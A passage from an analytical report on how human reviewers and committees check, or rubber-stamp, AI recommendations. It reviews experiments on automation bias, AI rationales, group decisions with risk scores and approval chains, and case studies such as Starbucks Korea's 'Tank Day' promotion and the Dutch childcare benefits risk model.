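Screeners helped by the AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Giving reasons for the AI's recommendations made no significant difference to how often screeners followed them on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, and the effect was as strong among experts as among non-experts. This is worrying because the need for subjective judgement is the usual argument for keeping a person involved.

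*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the experiment, covers 3,002 screening decisions. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but screeners who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only recommendations, despite agreeing with the AI more. This is evidence against the explanation that they agreed more because the reasons were good. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the research, in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. With rationales, screeners rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and made fewer of the overrides that would have corrected the AI. The size of the effect on quality is less certain than the rise in agreement, because expert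 panels can misjudge early-stage ideas and there were only 48 entries.

Explanations can also help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When shown only the AI's answer, participants agreed with 62.5% of the correct answers and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones. When the answer came with an explanation written by a language model, the figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Even with explanations, participants failed to recover from more than half of the wrong answers.

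The most likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. A reader told that a health project was rejected because it seems insufficiently innovative has nothing comparable to check, and may have only the fluency of the writing to go on. If this is right, written reasons are a fair safeguard for the parts of an appeal that depend on dates and documents, but a poor one for whether a claimant's excuse was reasonable.

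### Why people follow wrong advice

#### Saved effort

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Avoiding effort is an ordinary explanation for rubber-stamping, and many office systems make it easier to accept a recommendation, which takes one click, than to reject it, which requires filling in a form.

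Effort also explains why people don't read some explanations. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's reading of a passage by reading the passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so people accepted the AI's answer without doing either.

In the model by Aghion and Tirole, a principal checks less when the adviser is better informed. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, made a similar prediction for AI and tested it on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, because they put in less effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the principal is better off with the better-informed adviser despite checking less. The recruiters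 also saved effort, but their employer would have got worse decisions by giving them the better AI.

#### Trust learned from a good record

A reviewer who is willing to check advice may still not do so because she expects to find nothing wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5% of cases) than when it was supposedly still in training (4.6%). It made almost no difference whether they believed the adviser was an AI or a person.

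People's general attitudes towards AI may matter too, not only the record of a particular machine. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Each of the 80 faces came with guidance, supposedly from people or from an AI, that was right exactly half the time and therefore worthless. Among those who received "AI" guidance, people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling the faces apart. In the group with "human" guidance, trust in other people was not linked to worse performance. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so people who like AI may differ in other ways that explain the result. But Shaw and Nave found the same pattern with trust in AI, and it also appeared in the annotation experiment with favourable attitudes.

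When a machine has a good record, reviewers can follow more of its wrong advice and still make fewer wrong decisions, which makes it harder to call their deference a bias. Suppose an old machine is wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000 and its reviewer follows it in 40% of those, making 80 wrong decisions. A new machine is wrong in only 20 cases out of 1,000, and the reviewer, by now complacent, follows it in 90% of those, making 18 wrong decisions. (Both examples assume that she never overturns correct advice.) Her rate of over-reliance has more than doubled, but claimants are much better off. A high rate of over-reliance therefore shows that the human check corrects few of the machine's errors, not that the decisions are bad.

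*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, explains that modern AI tools fail rarely but unpredictably, and that motivating people to watch them costs more as the tools become more reliable. As a rough calculation, suppose a proper check takes $20 worth of a reviewer's effort and the only reward is a bonus for each error caught. The bonus then has to be at least $20 divided by the error rate, which is $400 when 5% of recommendations are wrong and $20,000 when 0.1% are.

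#### Time pressure

The evidence is mixed on whether people follow AI more when they are hurried. When Rosbach and colleagues limited the experts' time, the experts did not accept wrong advice more often, but they relied on the AI more and made larger errors when they were misled. In Shaw and Nave's second study, with 485 people, participants who had 30 seconds for each puzzle followed wrong advice in 72.3% of the cases in which they consulted the chatbot, compared with 74.6% for those with unlimited time.

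The time limit also made participants who rejected a wrong answer less likely to find the right one. A reviewer with three minutes may sense that a recommendation is wrong but not have time to work out the right decision.

#### Fear of blame

People sometimes follow advice that they think is wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra penalty for mistakes people make when they go against the machine's recommendation. The penalty may be an audit, a public outcry, or just the sharper regret people tend to feel about a loss they could have avoided by doing the expected thing.

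Take a judge who has to decide whether to release a defendant on bail. Let *a* be the cost of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and *b* the cost of releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear. If *p* is the probability of trouble, release has an expected cost of *pb* and detention of (1 − *p*)*a*. The judge should therefore release the defendant when

*p* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *b*)

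Now add a penalty *d* for releasing someone against a recommendation to detain, when it turns out badly. The judge's threshold becomes

*p* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*)

With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *d* = 5, the threshold drops from 20% to 10%. If the judge puts a defendant's risk at 15% after taking the recommendation into account, she thinks he should be released but detains him. Whatever she learned about him in the courtroom has no effect on the outcome.

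The model has a matching penalty for detaining someone against a recommendation to release. That penalty is probably small in practice, because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released. Fear of blame would then push judges mainly towards detention.

This mechanism differs from the others because the judge's beliefs are accurate. Training her to be more sceptical of the machine would not help, because she is already sceptical. McLaughlin and Spiess offer a theory of this mechanism but do not measure it. The laboratory experiments cannot measure it either, because participants do not risk their careers by contradicting a chatbot.

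### Money and feedback

If saved effort and misplaced trust cause over-reliance, paying people for correct answers and showing them their mistakes should reduce it. Shaw and Nave tested both together in their third study, with 450 people. Half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

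The bonus and feedback raised accuracy with wrong advice from 30.7% to 45.5%, but they also raised accuracy on a puzzle that each participant attempted without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points among participants without the bonus and feedback and by about 19 points among those with them. The difference between these gaps is within the range of chance, and there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

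The study also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters because employers can pay bonuses, but few can tell a reviewer within seconds whether her decision was correct. A parole board may wait years to learn whether it was right to release someone, and it never finds out if it refuses parole.

### When people reject good advice

A long line of research reports the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement even with evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement.

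In their own experiment, Kahn and colleagues report far more aversion than automation bias. When the advice was correct, participants failed to switch in about 45% of trials, and cadets did so as often as the public. I would not put much weight on that figure, because it seems to include nearly every easy round in which cadets had AI advice, even those in which they were right from the start and had no reason to switch. The figure covers 516 trials for the cadets, and 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, would give about 524. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

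Other evidence for aversion to algorithms is firmer. Shaw and Nave cite 2015 work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. They contrast this with a 2019 paper by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, which found that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. Both findings can be true because the participants were in different situations.

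Whether a person follows a machine's advice seems to depend mainly on how her trust in it compares with her confidence in herself. John Lee and Neville Moray described this trade-off in 1992, and much of the later evidence fits it. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more experience, and those who were surer of their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. A person who has just watched the machine fail trusts it less. Someone facing a puzzle she can't solve has little confidence in her own judgment and will probably accept the machine's answer.

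Seeing an AI make errors doesn't always make people averse to its advice. In Shaw and Nave's third study, participants who received feedback learned that the chatbot was often wrong, but they still followed its correct answers more than participants without feedback did. They could check a suspicious answer by working through the puzzle. When a reviewer can't check the advice, as with a risk score from a system she can't inspect, seeing a mistake can only make her trust every score a little less. She will then reject some good advice along with the bad.

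The same person can therefore be prone to both errors, following the machine too readily on subjects she feels unsure about and overruling it too readily on subjects she feels she knows well. Reducing one error does not necessarily reduce the other. An office that warns its staff about automation bias may get more overrides without getting better ones. To find out, it would have to measure how often staff override wrong recommendations and how often they override correct ones.

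### An hour in the laboratory and years in a job

All these experiments are short. In an interview in Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw cautioned that the puzzle studies isolate the effect under controlled conditions and do not show how people use AI in daily life. Shaw named field studies in medicine, law and education as the next step. Until those exist, anyone who applies the laboratory rates to a court or a benefit office has to guess how several differences between the settings would change the rates.

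The largest difference between experiments and real work is probably the error rate. To get enough data in an hour, researchers make the machine wrong in a large share of cases, often half, while a working system might be wrong in one case out of fifty. If trust grows with a good record, people at work should be more complacent than people in experiments, and the laboratory figures for following wrong advice are too low. On the other hand, a caseworker who has used the same system for three years may have learned that it misreads handwritten letters and will check those, whereas participants can't learn a system's weak spots from ten aircraft.

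Skills can also fade. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopy came to perform worse without it. An experiment that compares people with and without a machine on the same day doesn't measure this decline. If a reviewer's skill declines over the years, she will catch fewer errors even if she tries as hard as ever, and the machine will look increasingly good compared with what she would have decided alone.

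Researchers have also neglected errors of omission in laboratory experiments. In the experiment with the cadets, participants could not make one because they could revise their answers only after receiving advice. Yet much office software flags some cases and passes the rest. If a fraud system does not flag a case, there may be no recommendation to approve and no record that anyone failed to check it.

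Measuring over-reliance in real workplaces would settle some of this, but it is hard even for a willing employer. A reviewer who handles 1,000 cases a year with a machine that is wrong in 1% of them sees ten errors. If she tends to follow half of the machine's errors, she could easily follow anywhere from two to eight in a given year. To count them, somebody else must first find out which ten cases the machine got wrong.

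## Whether a committee checks the machine better than one person

Institutions often respond to the weakness of a single reviewer by adding more. Parole boards, tender committees and appeals panels all rest partly on the belief that a group will catch a mistake that one member misses. A good mathematical argument supports this belief, but it assumes that members make their mistakes independently, which may no longer be true once the same machine advises all of them.

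### The jury theorem with a machine added

The French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. If *p* is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

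Let each of the five members of the appeals panel be right in 70% of cases. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are, so its accuracy is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

A machine that is right in 80% of cases now advises the panel. Any member who copies it improves from 70% to 80% accuracy. But if all five copy it, the vote contains only one opinion, and the panel's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 80%.

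The panel does better if its members judge first and then count the machine's answer as an extra vote. When errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is its log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That is 0.85 for a member and 1.39 for the machine, so the machine's vote is worth about 1.6 members. It can reverse a 3–2 majority but not a 4–1 majority. At least four members are right in 52.8% of cases, and then the machine doesn't matter. The members split 3–2, one way or the other, in 44.1% of cases, and then the machine settles it. The panel's accuracy is therefore

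0.528 + 0.441 × 0.8 = 0.881

This beats both the panel without the machine and the machine without the panel. The calculation also assumes that the two outcomes are equally likely to be correct, that the people and the machine are each as accurate on one outcome as on the other, and that the panel knows how accurate everyone is, which few real panels do.

The better the machine, the less the members can add:

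| Machine's accuracy | All five defer | Members judge first, machine has a weighted vote | Smallest majority that overrules the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 88.1% | 4–1 |
| 90% | 90% | 92.5% | 4–1 |
| 95% | 95% | 95.6% | 5–0 |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | none |

If five members are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, the odds that they are right when they all agree are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. A machine that is right in 98.6% of cases has the same odds. If the machine is more accurate than that, even a unanimous panel should defer to it, and accuracy no longer gives a reason to count human votes. This is probably the clearest argument for treating deference as delegation to a better adviser.

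The 98.6% figure depends heavily on how good the members are. If each of them is right 80% of the time, the machine has to reach 99.9%. The calculation also uses the same accuracy rates for every file. A panel that has just heard a claimant explain something that is not in the file may be far more than 70% likely to be right on that case, and should then overrule a machine that is better on average. If the members stop forming their own views, nobody has anything to compare the machine's recommendations with when its accuracy drops.

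### When voting makes over-reliance worse

Few members copy a machine every time. Suppose each of the five sees the recommendation first, copies it in a random half of the files, and judges the other half alone. The panel is then right in 82.6% of cases, slightly less often than with no machine.

More worryingly, the committee does worse than a single member when the machine is wrong. Each member follows the wrong advice in 65% of those files, but the majority does so in 76%. This follows from Condorcet's theorem, because when each member is more likely to be wrong than right, adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely. If the members copy the machine in only a quarter of the files, each follows wrong advice 47.5% of the time and the majority 45%, so the vote helps a little.

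Under these assumptions, a majority vote is a better check than one member only if each member resists wrong advice more than half the time. Experiments with individuals have found rates both above and below half. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers followed 79.8% of the wrong answers they asked for, and a majority of five such people would follow 94% of them. The West Point cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of the trials with wrong advice, and a majority of five such people would do so in about 0.5%. So whether a committee is a good safeguard may depend less on its size than on how often its members would resist wrong advice alone.

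### Ninety-two groups and a risk score

Real committees also discuss their decisions, which the theorem leaves out. For *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The workers saw eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system that several American states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone, and another 233 formed 92 groups of two or three that discussed each defendant in a chatroom until they agreed. Each person judged six defendants in the main part of the experiment and earned 40 cents for each correct answer.

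| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the machine | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Overrode it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Made the correct decision | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but that is little evidence either way on whether groups decide better. COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the profiles, so following it more often could make little difference to accuracy. If groups and individuals each followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as they did here, groups would be more accurate with any machine that is right in more than about 54% of cases. With a machine that is right in 90% of cases, their accuracy would be ten percentage points higher.

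However, the groups were worse at checking the machine. They corrected 32% of its errors, while individuals corrected 47%. Neither was good at telling wrong predictions from right ones. Individuals overrode wrong predictions only 10 percentage points more often than right ones, and groups only 8.

The groups' chats suggest that they agreed with COMPAS so often partly because some used it as a tiebreaker. In one group, a member wrote "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine", and another went along. When a group of two breaks ties this way, one member's support is enough for COMPAS's recommendation to be adopted.

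A rough calculation suggests that tiebreaking could account for most of the groups' extra over-reliance. Forty-three of the 92 groups had only two members by the time they decided, so they had no majority when the members disagreed. If each person followed a wrong prediction 53% of the time, as the individuals did, and every divided pair went with the machine, pairs would follow 78% of wrong predictions, because both members would reject one only 22% of the time. Groups of three that decided by majority would follow about 54%. Across all the groups this gives 65%, close to the 68% that Chiang and colleagues observed. For correct predictions, the same calculation gives an override rate of 23%, and the observed rate was 24%. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores how members persuaded each other. Comparing pairs with groups of three would be a simple test of the explanation.

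Discussion sometimes helped. In another group, the first person to write thought the case could go either way and mentioned that the machine predicted a new offence. A second member pointed out that this was only the defendant's second offence and that he or she had committed the first as a juvenile, and the others agreed to overrule the machine. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups accept a recommendation when their members have weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when someone has a strong opinion against it. Consistent with this, groups were more confident than individuals when they rejected a wrong prediction (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale).

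Groups were also more even-handed between races on one measure. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, compared with 1.8 points for groups. A measure of over-reliance would miss this advantage.

#### Members who think differently

Choosing members who think differently might reduce excessive agreement with the machine, but it may not make a group more accurate. Chiang and colleagues had participants predict reoffending without the machine before the main experiment, and used those answers to measure how much weight each person gave to a defendant's race and to the seriousness of the charge. Groups in which even the two most similar members weighed these factors differently agreed with COMPAS in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other groups. The more diverse groups were no more accurate, so they seem to have rejected good and bad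 predictions alike.

The diverse groups were also less even-handed on one test. When two profiles differed only in race, they tended to rate the Black defendant as lower risk, while the other groups rated the two about equally.

Only 13 of the 92 groups counted as diverse, and Chiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. The diverse groups followed the machine less, which also fits poorly with the tiebreaker explanation. People who think differently should disagree more often, which would give the machine more ties to break.

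#### An older result from aviation

Aviation psychologists had studied the same question two decades earlier, because airlines rely on a second pilot to catch the first pilot's mistakes. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss problems the automation had not reported and to follow instructions that their other instruments contradicted. In a 2001 study, Mosier and colleagues found that automation bias persisted in professional aircrews. Cockpit crews have clear roles and training in cross-checking, which Chiang's anonymous online groups lacked, so inexperience can't fully explain why groups over-rely on automation.

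### Students who relied on the machine less

Natali, Marconi and colleagues found the opposite in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 Master's students. Twenty-two worked alone with an AI, and the others formed six teams of four (though the error counts in the results imply seven teams). The AI was a mock chatbot with scripted answers and reasons. It got the first nine puzzles right and six of the last ten wrong.

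Teams abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one less often than individuals did. They also got more answers right, between 75% and 79% depending on the procedure, compared with 69% for individuals with the AI and 68% for the AI alone. The teams' lead over the AI could be due to chance.

The two experiments differ in many ways, some of which can explain the conflict better than others.

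The machine itself seems the least likely explanation. Both machines were mediocre, and the chatbot's perfect early record and the reasons it gave should have encouraged teams to follow it.

The type of task is a more likely explanation for why some groups catch the machine's errors and others don't. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, so one correct member may be enough to correct the team, but nobody can prove in the same way that a defendant will reoffend. An appeals panel has to answer some questions that allow this kind of proof and some that don't.

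When people see the AI's answer probably matters too. Natali's students all wrote down a private answer before they saw the AI's, while Chiang's participants saw the machine's prediction along with the defendant's profile. The students could therefore bring their own answers to the discussion, as well as their opinions of the AI's.

The conflict may also be partly a matter of definition, because Chiang and colleagues measured over-reliance, while Natali and colleagues counted only the correct first answers that wrong advice overturned.

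Finally, six or seven teams are very few, and one unusually stubborn or clever team could change the result. The experiment by Chiang and colleagues therefore deserves more weight for now, but its findings apply mainly to strangers who see the machine's answer first and can't check it. An experiment that gave both kinds of task to many groups, and had half of them write down private answers first, would provide much stronger evidence.

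Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers improves people's performance more than anything else, but their figures are less clear. Some teams discussed each puzzle before they saw the AI's advice, so the effect of discussion can be separated from that of the advice. Combining the members' private answers gave 38 errors across these teams. Discussion reduced this to 32, and the AI's advice, with another minute to talk, reduced it to 19. In this comparison, the AI's advice removed about twice as many errors as the earlier discussion.

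### Committees whose members know different things

All five members of an appeals panel have access to the same file, but many committees exist because their members know different things, as when a surgeon, a nurse and a social worker decide together about a patient. Such groups are bad at pooling what they know because they spend most of their time on facts that everyone already has.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested whether an AI could help. They asked 81 small teams of students to choose the best of four candidates for a job as a pilot. Three information sheets held 40 facts, of which 16 appeared on every sheet and 24 on only one. The shared facts made the best candidate look weak. A team that put all 40 together would see that this candidate had seven good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and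 six bad.

Some teams had a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, now several generations old. In some of these teams, Alex had all 40 facts and recommended the right candidate. In others, Alex replaced the third member, had only one sheet and recommended a wrong candidate. The researchers did not tell the teams how much information Alex had.

| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with one sheet |
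|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Unshared facts that came up in discussion | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Accepted the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |

The fully informed AI made a large difference. Teams that had it discussed more facts than teams without AI, and many gave up the candidate they had preferred at the start. These teams seem to have used the advice well, but the AI always recommended the right candidate, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed if it had all the facts but weighed them badly.

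The teams with the partly informed AI rejected its wrong recommendation more often than not, which makes them good overseers by the usual measure. But they chose the right candidate no more often than teams with no AI. They mostly returned to the candidates they had favoured before the discussion. All eight teams that chose the right candidate included someone who had preferred that candidate from the beginning.

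Zercher and colleagues think the problem was that nobody could confirm what Alex told them. When Alex had all the facts, at least one person on the team could vouch for each one. When it had only one sheet, it had eight facts that nobody else had. The teams discussed these at length, but they trusted Alex less and made poor use of what it told them. So when a committee rightly rejects a machine's recommendation, it can also lose the information it needed to make a better decision.

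The partly informed condition had two people per team and the others had three, so team size may also have affected the result. Still, the result suggests that human members check a machine well when their information overlaps with the machine's, but poorly when it has information they lack. Such gaps are likely to become more common as models read more documents than any committee member has time to read.

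### Advice from several machines

If adding people doesn't reliably improve the check, an office might try adding machines. If the machines' errors were independent and each machine were right in 70% of cases, a majority vote of three would be right in 78.4% of cases, and a majority vote of five would be right in 83.7%, the same as the human panel.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use AI advice. Participants worked alone, using short profiles to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone would want a second date. They gave a first answer, saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

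On two of the three tasks, people who had three AIs did better than people who had one. On the income task, for example, accuracy rose from about 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs gave no significant improvement over one on any task. The AIs were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped a good deal, which would limit the benefit of adding more. People also struggled to use the advice when five AIs split three to two.

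The effect of unanimity is more relevant to rubber-stamping. The table shows how often people advised by three AIs kept their own correct first answer when most of the AIs were wrong.

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting AI made people much more likely to stand by a correct answer. It reduced the pressure to conform, and because there were only two possible answers, dissenting also meant agreeing with them, which gave them some evidence that they were right.

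Unanimity also helped people whose first answer was wrong, who switched to the right answer more often when all three AIs were right than when only two were. In a second study, giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone made them seem more human but had no significant effect on accuracy or on how much people relied on them.

A committee risks mistaking agreement among machines for independent confirmation. If all five members of the appeals panel privately ask a chatbot for an opinion before the meeting, and the chatbots all run on the same model, the panel may begin with five matching opinions from one source. The same is true on a larger scale when many institutions use the same models.

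### Seven signatures at Starbucks Korea

Institutions often approve proposals through a chain of people, without a vote. Each person signs and passes the proposal to the next, and any of them can stop it. In theory this is a very strict check. If seven people review a proposal independently and each has a 50% chance of noticing a problem, at least one will notice it 99.2% of the time.

On 18 May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched an online promotion called "Tank Day" for a large tumbler known as the Tank. South Koreans commemorate the 1980 Gwangju uprising on that date, when martial law troops massacred protesters. The promotion also used the slogan "Tak on the desk!", after the sound of a tumbler landing on a table. In 1987, police claimed that Park Jong-chol, a student who had died under torture, collapsed when an investigator struck a desk with a "tak".

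The company suspended the promotion within hours (The Korea Times' *Shinsegae chief to become co-CEO of Starbucks Korea after botched marketing*, 2026). Sales fell sharply, and in June it closed all its stores early for a day to train staff in history and social sensitivity (AsiaOne's *Starbucks Korea to give staff history training after backlash over marketing campaign*, 2026). In August, police searched its headquarters over allegations of insult (The Korea Times' *Police raid Starbucks Korea over controversial promotional event*, 2026).

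In *Was the Starbucks Korea 'Tank Day' fiasco caused by AI?*, the columnist Michael Breen (2026) wrote that the company's internal inquiry found seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process. Some approved the promotion without opening the attachments, and nobody raised the historical problem.

By Breen's account, the seven managers approved the "Tank Day" theme and the date, which the sales team had chosen largely for commercial reasons. Staff reportedly added the slogan later and never sent it up for approval. The evidence therefore doesn't support some people's view that the managers approved a slogan written by AI. The headline of ynet's *שיעור בהיסטוריה במקום קפה* (2026), an Israeli news report, blames AI for the store closures, and the report quotes a statement that the marketing staff had consulted AI, but this doesn't establish that AI wrote the slogan. Breen treats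 over-reliance on AI only as a possible cause. His account may be incomplete, because some employees refused to give investigators their phones.

Breen argues that the promotion went ahead because AI did not warn anyone, and that AI lacks the historical instinct to do so. The second claim is doubtful, because the history of 18 May is very well documented and a current model would probably have mentioned it if someone had asked whether the date was a problem. If the staff did rely on AI, it is more likely that they never asked about the date and took the lack of a warning to mean there was no problem.

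The case is therefore weak evidence about AI, but it is a good illustration of how a chain of approvals can fail.

#### How one signature weakens the next

When people approve a proposal one after another, each has less reason than the last to check it, because a signature indicates that somebody already has. Suppose one proposal in ten has a serious problem, and the second person believes that the first catches 80% of problems and never stops a good proposal. After seeing the first signature, she should put the chance of a problem at 2.2%. The third person, who sees two signatures and reasons the same way, should put it at 0.4%.

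This reasoning is sound if the earlier people checked. If the first person signed without reading, the signature is no evidence that the recommendation is right, but it looks the same as one given after a review. The second person then checks less because of a review that never happened, and adds another signature for the third person to rely on. People at the start of the chain can also check less because they know others will check after them. If each of the seven notices a problem less than about 9% of the time, the whole chain is a worse check than one person who notices it half the time.

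A machine's recommendation can have the same effect as the first signature. If the signers know that an AI has already screened the proposal, even the first of them may assume that the main check has been done.

Psychologists use the term *diffusion of responsibility* for the tendency to feel less responsible for an outcome when more people share it. Chiang and colleagues collected some evidence on this by having participants divide the credit or blame between themselves, the machine and any teammates after learning whether each prediction was correct. When the decision was correct, people who had worked alone gave themselves about 55% of the credit, and group members gave themselves about 34%.

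Chiang and colleagues found no sign that groups shifted extra blame to the machine when it was wrong. Relative to an equal share, group members took about as much blame as people who had decided alone. But an equal share is a half for someone working alone with a machine and a third for someone who also has teammates. Group members may therefore have felt less responsible because there were more parties to share the blame. Participants gave these ratings after the decisions, so the ratings don't show that feeling less responsible made anyone check less carefully.

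Starbucks Korea has since introduced an internal checklist on social sensitivity, according to Seoul Shinmun's *스타벅스 22일 조기 영업종료…정용진·직원 역사교육 받는다* (2026). The checklist may get people to open the attachments, and someone who has to answer a question about the date is more likely to think about it. But it would not have stopped the slogan, which reportedly never reached the people who were supposed to approve it.

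## The record in welfare offices, courts, armies and ministries

Experiments on individuals and groups can only suggest what happens in a real office. Records from institutions are a better guide, but few of them show who could reject the AI's recommendations, how often they did so, which recommendations were wrong and who noticed.

### School boards that ignored a score

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes an experiment that was closer to office work than most. Dutch participants acted as the board of a fictional high school that had three new teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half that consultants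 had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe.

| Participants | Dropped the teacher with the lowest score when it came from an algorithm | When it came from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

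More than three quarters of every group dropped the teacher with the worst written assessment instead. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by comparing how readily people follow an algorithm with how readily they follow a human expert who gives the same advice. They found no sign of it in any of the three experiments, and the civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert.

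This is good news about deference, but the task had no right answer, so it can't tell us whether participants were right to ignore the score. If it really was 95% accurate, most of them probably should have given it more weight. They also had a paragraph of prose to set against a bare number. A board that received both from the same language model would have had no such contrast. (The experiment was inspired by Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher whose employer dismissed her because of an algorithm's score, despite her good record. So at least one real employer did what most participants refused to do.)

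The second experiment also tested selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname, and for others she was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Participants of Dutch descent dropped her in 8.6% of cases when she had the Dutch name and 12.3% when she was El Amrani.

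That result is weaker than it looks, because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one. Most of the difference also came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Their rate rose from 6.2% to 12.9%, while the rate among people who thought an algorithm had produced it rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. The gap between these two increases could be due to chance, but the experiment offers little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

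The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dropping El Amrani less often than the teacher with the Dutch name (5.0% against 8.3%). They answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. They may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, since a government-owned research programme ran the survey.

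### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and made them repay childcare benefit, often a full year's worth at a time. An analysis from the University of Antwerp puts the average demand at €27,500 to €30,000. The scandal has become a standard example of officials obeying a biased algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call it a textbook case of human and algorithmic bias combining. Documents the Dutch state has since published support only part of that reading.

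#### What the risk model did

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, gives the most detailed official description of the model. Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored pending applications for childcare and rent benefit from 0 to 1 for the risk that they contained errors. The average score was 0.05. The benefits office sent the applications with the highest scores to its reviewers, who checked them against the law and could ask the applicant for documents. The office held back any new benefit or increase until the reviewers had finished.

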